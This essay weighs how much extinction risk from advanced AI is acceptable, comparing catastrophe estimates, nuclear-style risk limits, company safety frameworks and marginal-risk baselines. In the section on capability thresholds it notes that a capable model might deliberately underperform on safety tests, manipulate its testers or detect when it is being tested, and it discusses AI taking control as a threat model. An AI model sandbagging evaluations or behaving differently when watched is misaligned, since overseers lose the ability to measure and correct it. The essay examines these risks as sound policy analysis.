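# How much risk from advanced AI is acceptable, and who bears it

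## The dispute and the terms it uses

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial intelligence that does nearly all intellectual work better than people do. Many AI researchers, including some at those companies, think such a system might kill everyone. Many of them also expect enormous gains if it does not, especially in medicine and economic growth. The dispute is about whether to take that chance and who has the right to take it. Such warnings go back at least to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Ball notes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). They did not reach most of the public until September 2026.

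On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes the reply and notes that the figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast.

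Some later accounts conflated Coxon's statement with Hubinger's. Coxon gave no probability, writing only that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (about 2030). Hubinger's figure covers the ten years to 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates the figure as the chance of destruction by 2030, which is a considerably stronger claim.

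Coxon also offered little proof. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon produced no documents, examples of misconduct or proposals. The complaint about evidence is fair, since Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. The complaint about proposals goes too far. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes much of the post, in which Coxon welcomed agreements between American companies on the pace of development and wrote that stopping a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Such a halt, whether temporary or indefinite, is called a moratorium. The two posts are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but rather weak evidence that they are right.

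### Catastrophe, probability and expected value

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explicitly includes economic and military ability in its definition. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as AI systems taking control of the world for good and leaving people no say in it. The catastrophe probability is the estimated chance that building advanced AI causes such an outcome. Researchers often call it P(doom), but they define "doom" differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's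 how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Expected value is a standard way to weigh a probable gain against an improbable disaster. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has a 95% chance of producing a benefit worth 100 units and a 5% chance of doing damage worth 1,000. Its expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so it does good on average. If the chance of damage rises to 10%, the expected value falls to 90 − 100 = −10, even though the project would succeed nine times in ten. The break-even probability of damage is 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. For any gain G and loss L, it is G / (G + L).

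By the same arithmetic, small changes in probability can amount to large numbers of lives. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, because the world has more than eight billion people. Either AI kills everyone or it does not, and the mathematicians' work would most likely not change which happens. The eight million is an average over possible futures, not a count of people anyone could identify, and people in this dispute who distrust expected value often distrust this averaging.

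### How likely, and how likely is too likely

Whether to keep building advanced AI depends on both the probability of catastrophe and the risk limit, which is the highest probability or expected amount of harm that a person or rule will accept for a given gain. People often argue about one while thinking they are arguing about the other. Hubinger's 10% probability of catastrophe justifies stopping only if 10% is above the limit.

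Many readers immediately added that premise themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and regulators of dangerous industries set their limits far lower. The comparison is about how much risk is acceptable, and it gives no reason to think that 10% is the right estimate of the risk from AI.

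Since a person can combine any view of the odds with any view of the limit, there are roughly four positions.

| | Low limit | High limit, or little concern with limits |
|---|---|---|
| **High odds of catastrophe** | Stop building: MIRI | Accept the gamble: people who give double-digit odds and build anyway |
| **Low odds of catastrophe** | Take precautions anyway: sceptics about superintelligence who still want the riskiest systems stopped | Go ahead: many accelerationists |

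MIRI argues that AI progress will not halt at the human level, and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals. In its view, those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and a system that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal. It concludes that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". At odds like these, the exact limit on acceptable risk hardly matters, because even someone willing to accept a 40% risk would have to stop.

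Even people who doubt that catastrophe is likely can support precautions if they set a low limit on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, does not believe that agents driven by language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still wants companies to stop strengthening a narrow class of these agents, those that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. This is partly because they could do great harm well short of extinction, so his limit covers more than the probability of catastrophe. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* sets a very low bar for concern. On its premises, there is a credible near-term risk if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving. The chance of extinction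 would be lower still, since humanity might well survive the technology. The paper therefore calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures, but not a moratorium.

Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible, and many of them think the odds of catastrophe are negligible, which would make a limit on the risk unnecessary. The investor Marc Andreessen has put the probability at zero. But people can think the odds are low without being accelerationists. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, gives two reasons for thinking extinction unlikely: an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and people could fight a hostile AI with comparably powerful AIs of their own. Yet Franzen favours international cooperation on AI security and worries mainly about humans who would use AI to hurt other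 humans. Much of the disagreement about the odds concerns the first reason, which MIRI disputes because it thinks greater intelligence does nothing to give an AI the right goals.

The remaining position is the hardest to interpret from outside. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, both give double-digit odds but still build advanced AI. Some people in this position think the possible gains justify the risk, so they have a high limit in the strict sense. Others would rather that nobody built superintelligence, but think a less careful rival will build it if they stop. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, gave commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as reasons why companies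 keep building. Coxon and Hubinger both take extinction seriously, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. That alone does not show that Hubinger has the higher limit, since he may think that leaving would not make anyone safer.

### How widely the estimates differ

Published estimates of the catastrophe probability run from zero to near certainty.

| Who | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Axios |
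| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | above 95% | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% | Shendruk |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | 10–30% | Shendruk |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Shendruk |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | Axios |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | above 0% | Shendruk |
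| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (October 2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, near the middle of the range of estimates. He calls for a pause in AI development now.

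These figures measure different things. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction. Other statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, said that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Conditional and unconditional figures can differ widely and still be consistent. Suppose someone sees a 15% chance of superintelligence by 2036 with today's methods, and a 90% chance that it would then kill everyone within that time. Their ten-year figure is 0.15 × 0.9, or 13.5%, which is close to Hubinger's, although the 90% resembles MIRI's view. *Published p(doom)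 estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against direct comparison for this reason.

Even so, different definitions cannot explain the whole spread of estimates. MIRI quotes Hinton giving both 10% within 20 years and, in April 2024, more than 50%. On 9 September 2026 he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on British television.

Surveys produce lower estimates than most of the famous individuals give. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, its probability cannot exceed the total, so the difference must come from the wording or from who answered. In a forecasting tournament that began the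 same year, 169 experts in AI and forecasting estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Shendruk reports that the highest median of any group was 4.75%, with individual answers between 0% and about 75%. Both exercises predate most recent progress in AI, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

Shendruk considers the lack of data behind these estimates a deeper problem than their spread. A rain forecast rests on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights, but Shendruk calls a catastrophe probability "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many hunches does not produce data. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that journalists and the public treat a figure like Hubinger's as expert knowledge, although no field has a record of predicting such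 an event. Hinton largely concedes the point and has called all such numbers wild guesses.

The objection is right that the estimates are imprecise, but this counts against low estimates as much as high ones. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the probability can't use that as a reason to call it negligible. Newport and Franzen do give separate reasons for their low odds. Irving also disclaims precision, and uses the 50% to convey that the fundamental debates are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course. If that is correct, people will have to choose a limit and act on it while the plausible odds still range from perhaps 1% to 50% or more.

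Gowers, a Fields medallist with no expertise in AI safety, described in October 2026 what it is like to form a view from the outside. He had always worried more about climate change than about AI, and he had avoided reading about extinction risk, partly because he feared it would give him moral duties he didn't want. In January 2025 his main argument against the risk was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now regards his earlier objections as first-layer arguments, which come to mind immediately and which specialists have long had replies to. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, Gowers joined its advisory panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He hopes his readers will take the problem more seriously, but says he is far too uncertain to press any particular position on them.

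Other mathematicians were less hesitant, and in September 42 who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger. Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see how fast AI is developing without relying on what the companies tell them. This answers the suspicion that the companies exaggerate their progress, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on people.

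### What sets this risk apart

People can learn from most industrial accidents. After an airliner crashes, for example, investigators look for the cause and engineers change the design. An AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to investigate the cause or receive compensation, and no later success could make up for the loss.

Extinction caused by advanced AI would kill everyone together. If each of the world's 8.3 billion people separately runs a 10% chance of dying, expected deaths are 830 million, and about nine-tenths of humanity is practically certain to survive. If a single event has a 10% chance of killing them all, expected deaths are the same, but there is a 10% chance that nobody survives. A limit on expected deaths treats the two cases alike, so anyone who thinks the second is worse also needs a limit on the probability of extinction.

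The people who take the risk expect to profit from it. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan. Critics such as Shendruk suspect that talk of extinction is good for business, because it makes the product sound powerful and draws attention away from the harm that AI already does. That theory is harder to apply to Coxon, who told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still owns a stake in OpenAI. For founders and investors, money could distort the stated odds in either direction. Its effect on how much risk they will accept is easier to predict, since a person with a large stake in success has a reason to accept more risk than someone who faces the same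 death and owns no shares.

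## How a limit on acceptable risk is set

Nuclear operators in Britain also profit from the risks they take, but they do not decide alone how much risk their neighbours must bear. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) compare each site with published limits. In the latest draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Workers, who chose the job and are paid for it, have an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. These figures all describe one person's risk over a year, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the public's limits per plant-year, which makes them look like limits on the risk from each reactor.

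Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a case about whether the Board should have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, the Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. The greater the risk, the less weight the cost of those measures carries.

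Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. Over 40 years, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 40 / 100,000 = 0.4. A new valve that halves the risk would prevent 0.2 deaths on average. If the operator values preventing one death at £10 million, the valve is worth £2 million. The operator must fit it if it costs £1 million, and probably also if it costs £3 million, because British practice excuses an operator only when the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. At £500 million the operator could refuse. If the risk is above the upper limit, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, requires action almost irrespective of cost.

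The upper limit is still not absolute, because the legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors use the numbers only as guidance. An ageing plant above the limit can keep running for a while if its operator shows that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to bring the risk down. Society tolerates a risk in the middle band without simply approving of it. The UK Ministry of Defence (2013), which uses the same scheme, distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People take an acceptable risk as it is, but they live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, and whoever controls it must keep it under review and reduce it further when they can.

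British inspectors apply a stricter limit to accidents that kill many people at once. The yearly chance of an accident at a site killing 100 or more people should stay below 1 in 100,000. If 100 neighbours each separately face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, everyone is within the individual limit. A single accident with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing all 100 has the same expected deaths, but its probability is ten times the limit for large accidents.

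Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is roughly 1% a year. That is 100 times the British limit for one member of the public and 1,000 times the limit for accidents that kill 100 or more. Averaging the risk over a longer period would not make it acceptable, since ONR tells inspectors not to accept a case that relies solely on averaging. Without that rule, a developer could spread a one-off 10% risk over a thousand years of prosperity and call it 1 in 10,000 a year.

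Nuclear limits do not automatically apply to AI. When HSE set out the approach, it said the same limits need not apply to every industry, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. But an AI limit 1,000 times higher needs a justification. The obvious one is the size of the possible gains, and some economists have built models that derive a limit from those gains.

### Five kinds of limit

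The nuclear limits are fixed probabilities. AI developers, regulators and critics also use or propose four other kinds of limit.

| Kind of limit | Example of a rule | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | The chance of this accident must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year | A credible probability | Takes no account of the gain |
| Expected harm | Probability × deaths must stay below one a year | A credible probability and severity | Treats one huge disaster like many small ones |
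| Capability threshold | A model that can do X needs safeguard Y | A reliable test for X | Leaves the remaining risk unstated |
| Marginal risk | A model must not add much to the risk that already exists | An agreed baseline | The baseline can rise |
| Absolute prohibition | Nobody may build X | A definition of X | Gives up the gain, however large |

A fixed limit on the probability of harm protects each person no matter how much others stand to gain. It works best where engineers can estimate that probability. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 showed how to make such estimates for nuclear plants by breaking a catastrophic failure down into smaller ones, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities. The method assumes that engineers can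 list the main ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fits language models poorly because they work in open-ended settings, how they reach decisions is hard to follow, and their errors can look like correct output.

A limit on expected harm puts likely small harms and unlikely large ones on the same scale. A company that allows itself one expected death a year may, each year, run a 1 in 100 chance of killing 100 people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000, or a 1 in 8.3 billion chance of killing everyone. Even a limit that sounds loose is therefore extremely strict for extinction. The company needs two estimates instead of one, the probability of the harm and its size, and an error in either changes the result proportionally.

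A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. Koessler's paper recommends choosing that level by working backwards from an acceptable probability of harm. Suppose a company decides that its model may create at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack. Its analysts estimate that a model able to guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen would create a 1 in 2,000 chance, and that safeguards stopping nine in ten attempts would cut this to 1 in 20,000. The company then sets the capability threshold at the ability to guide a novice and requires safeguards that stop nine in ten attempts. Staff can test the model's ability and its safeguards without estimating the chance of an attack before every release.

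According to Koessler and colleagues, writing the probability down first also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that whatever risk it faces is acceptable, and leaves the company free to change its safeguards as better ones appear. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a company bound by a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want the limit to inform decisions but not determine them. They also think regulators would have the most legitimacy in setting it.

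A capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests for that capability. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives three reasons to distrust these tests. Testers cannot cover every situation a model will encounter, and users have kept discovering new abilities months after a release. A capable model might deliberately do badly in a test. And because testers are exposed to the model, a dangerously manipulative one could influence them. Deliberate underperformance seems the most damaging problem, because the tests would then miss the models that people most need to catch.

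An absolute prohibition applies regardless of the expected gain. Jackson's paper traces the idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, whose supporters regard some risks as intolerable in principle. The clearest version forbids an act, as a ban on building superintelligence would. Inspectors could enforce such a ban without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, provided they could recognise the forbidden work early enough.

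A rule that forbids a risk is harder to set. NIST, the American standards agency, says developers should stop wherever "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage them sufficiently. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) quote this guidance in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* when they advise developers to set risk limits. But someone still has to decide how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as present, and how much management is enough. The nuclear regulator has the same difficulty with the largest releases of radiation, which it wants operators to "practically eliminate". An operator can show either that the release is physically impossible or that it is extremely unlikely, and the second option still depends on a judgment about probability.

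### What AI companies have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and most chose capability. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when the nonprofit SaferAI graded them.

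*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the grading in detail. Researchers scored every company from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and two colleagues then checked the scores for consistency. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

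Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Scores for setting a risk tolerance, or risk limit, were lower. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company stated a tolerance that combined a severity with a probability, and hardly any described asking outsiders what the tolerance should be.

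Companies did usually state a severity of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI names more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but does not set a tolerance for losing control of its models. Google DeepMind explicitly declines to set criteria for accepting the risk from misaligned models, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory. These documents show which disasters the companies want to avoid, but not whether they would release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one.

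These grades measure what companies have written down, so a company with careful private practices but a vague document would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises would score well. The benchmark is nuclear and aviation practice, which guarantees low marks for a young industry. The grades cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was replaced in February 2026. Other graders have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. These limitations don't affect the finding that matters most here, since anyone can check whether a published document contains a probability.

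A stated limit does little if nothing enforces it. xAI came third on risk tolerance but last on reducing risk, scoring 5%. It dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which it had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

### Common thresholds and the law

When companies set their own thresholds, the least careful one puts pressure on the rest to loosen theirs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum that outsiders could audit and any company could exceed. This is difficult because companies' existing rules differ, as the paper's comparison of their rules on hacking shows. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well defended targets, while Google DeepMind's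 depends on how much additional harm the model would lead to. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold for hacking.

The proposal puts these rules on one scale by translating them into expected harm. For each method of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage. Expected harm is then $100 million a year. If an AI model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. The estimate also depends on who gets the model. Restricting access to trusted customers lowers it, while letting anyone download the model can raise it, because users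 can then remove the safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues describe the values they put into this formula as illustrative. Their starting estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage is about $500 billion a year, within a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. They do not try to calculate expected harm from AI that automates AI research, which many people fear could lead to a loss of control. Instead, they propose measuring the normal pace of AI progress and treating a clear break from the trend as the threshold. This is a sensible alarm, but it does not set an acceptable chance of extinction. Expected harm works best for cybercrime, where there are many past attacks to learn from, and least well for loss of control, the risk at the centre of this dispute.

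California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also define catastrophe mainly by severity. Both require developers to address catastrophic risks, which Anterola's paper summarises as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Neither definition gives a numerical probability, and both put an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills everybody.

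SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A developer whose framework never states how much risk it will accept cannot violate the framework by taking too much risk. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

The EU leaves much of the choice to developers. They can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories set their own criteria for accepting each serious risk, explain them, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by those criteria. The code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them and that experts have not agreed on any. The Act itself sets one numerical threshold. It treats a model trained with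 more than 10²⁵ computing operations as posing systemic risk, and the model's developer then faces extra duties. The threshold is useful for choosing which models to examine, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Several companies assess a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. Their baseline is the risk from models that already exist. The idea has a sound basis. If a chemistry textbook already explains a dangerous procedure, a chatbot that repeats it does little extra harm, and withholding the chatbot would deprive honest users while preventing almost no harm. Marginal risk is also the right measure for a company that wants to know how much its own decision changes the risk.

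If the baseline includes other AI models, a limit on the risk each release adds can let total risk keep rising. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1%, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points to the current risk. If five companies each release two models, and every release adds 0.4 points, the rule allows all ten and the yearly chance rises to 5%.

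| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over current risk | Increase over the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 2nd | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 5th | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10th | 4.6% | 5.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

All ten releases pass, and together they multiply the risk by five. A single release that raised it from 1% to 5% would have failed by a wide margin. If the baseline had stayed at 1%, the second of the ten releases would have failed.

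Marginal risk can also fall to zero when several companies create the same danger. If two companies offer equally dangerous models, and either model alone would raise the yearly risk from 1% to 5%, withdrawing one leaves the risk at 5%, because attackers switch to the other. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although the two models together have added four percentage points. Some company frameworks anticipate roughly this situation. In the version of its policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic said that if another developer released dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small", and it might lower its own requirements. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta's goes further in one respect, because it commits the company to stop developing only those models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

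*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers do not agree on the baseline. For its hacking threshold, Google DeepMind compares a model with a world "without generative AI", which fixes the baseline in the past and so solves the problem of the ten small steps. But a fixed baseline does not settle what a company should do once its rivals have used up the permitted increase. Someone would need to limit the total increase and divide it among the companies, and no individual company has the authority to do that.

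### Limits on extinction itself

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded in a report that this was very unlikely, but still called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. Häggström sees a parallel in the 2023 report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and also asked for further research. Neither report gave a probability above which the risk would have been unacceptable.

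In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

This figure is a limit on acceptable risk, though some readers took it as Aaronson's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Häggström treats it as a limit on the risk from AI development in general, and explains it by the hope that AI will save people from other dangers. In the original bargain, however, the only benefit was knowledge. Aaronson makes the argument about other dangers in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he does estimate probabilities. He gives about a 2% chance that the race to build generative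 AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity. If those two chances are equal, AI development leaves the overall odds of survival roughly unchanged. Someone could accept that argument and still refuse to risk any lives to satisfy curiosity.

The bargain also assumes that people can't get the knowledge without the danger. Aaronson gave proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as one example of what a frighteningly intelligent model might do. If systems well short of superintelligence can supply answers like that, a 2% risk may be too high to accept for the remaining answers.

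Häggström does not try to prove that 2% is the wrong number. He accepts that the choice is a matter of individual judgement, though some people may find the figure shockingly large. His main objection concerns what happens when a company applies it to each release. If 2% is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every rival's models too. The chance of surviving n releases is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times:

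| Releases at 2% each | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 35 | 49% |

After 35 releases, extinction is more likely than survival. Several companies, each releasing several models a year, could reach that number in a few years.

This calculation assumes that every release carries a new 2% risk for those who have survived the earlier ones. That may be too pessimistic for small updates. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether a particular kind of model is dangerous, a safe first release is good evidence that a nearly identical second one will also be safe. In the extreme case, the whole risk comes from one possible flaw that all 35 models would share and that would cause harm at the first release, so the total risk stays at 2%. But each generation is more capable than the last, and the safety of a less capable model is fairly weak evidence that a more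 capable one is safe, particularly if the more capable one could detect when it was being tested. The true total is probably between 2% and the figure calculated above, and a limit per release does not control it.

A limit on total risk would solve the problem. To keep the combined risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06% (1 in 1,700). The companies would then have to share the allowance, as they would a fixed limit on marginal risk, and one careless company could use it all up with a single model.

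### Expected deaths at very low probabilities

A much lower limit still permits a large expected loss. If a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is 8,000. Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, but he does not conclude that the release would be wrong, because he distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm.

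The classic example is Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any worldly cost of believing in God. By similar reasoning, a person should hand their wallet to a stranger who promises a large enough reward, however implausible the promise. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning goes wrong and, if so, where.

Counting future people greatly increases the expected loss from even a tiny risk of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Some of his larger estimates include people who might settle other galaxies, and with those, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance means an expected loss of trillions. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to start a chain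 of events that ends in global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped start a world war. Taking the largest estimates literally would therefore rule out even everyday activities.

The limit on risk from AI cannot be zero, as some people demand, because no activity has zero risk. A rule that required zero risk would forbid everything, including a halt to AI development, which has some small chance of leading to disaster by another route. Häggström accepts this point. He would refuse a taxi driver's offer to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge at a 1% risk of killing the family, but he would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. This argument does not support a limit of 2%, or any other limit much above the risks that people already run.

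The figure of 8,000 expected deaths seems more reliable than the calculations about other galaxies, but its probability is at least as doubtful as the multiplication. It counts only people alive now, so the possible harm has an upper limit. It also uses a probability that other industries work with. British nuclear inspectors stop asking for improvements when a risk falls to one in a million, and aviation engineers routinely use smaller probabilities. However, AI developers lack the kind of evidence that supports such numbers in those industries. Nobody can currently tell a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a one-in-a-thousand chance, which would mean eight million expected deaths.

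Even a sound estimate of 8,000 expected deaths would not settle whether to go ahead with the release. An expected-value rule would permit it if it saved more than 8,000 lives on average, for example through better medicine. A nuclear inspector using the ALARP test would ask how much removing the risk would cost. At £10 million per prevented death, as in the valve example, eliminating a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify spending £80 billion. Häggström gives the expected deaths very serious weight but will not say how large a benefit would outweigh them.

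He also doesn't name his own Faust parameter, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. On that view, the puzzle about tiny probabilities has no bearing on what AI companies are doing now. It would matter only after the companies had shown that the risk was small, and he thinks it is their job to show that.

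## Extinction risk weighed against economic growth

Häggström leaves open how large a benefit would justify a given risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates an answer for faster economic growth. He supposes that AI can raise growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, at some risk of killing everyone. Jones deliberately chose an optimistic growth rate, and he calls his two values for the risk, 1% and 2% a year, "completely made up". He wanted to find out which assumptions matter most. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer, and on whether AI also helps people live longer.

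### What a year of life is worth

Jones compares income with survival using the value of a statistical life, a measure from safety regulation. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for road barriers that will, on average, prevent one death among them, they value a statistical life at $10 million, which is about what American agencies will spend to prevent one death. The figure reflects what people pay to reduce small risks, and few would accept certain death in exchange for that amount.

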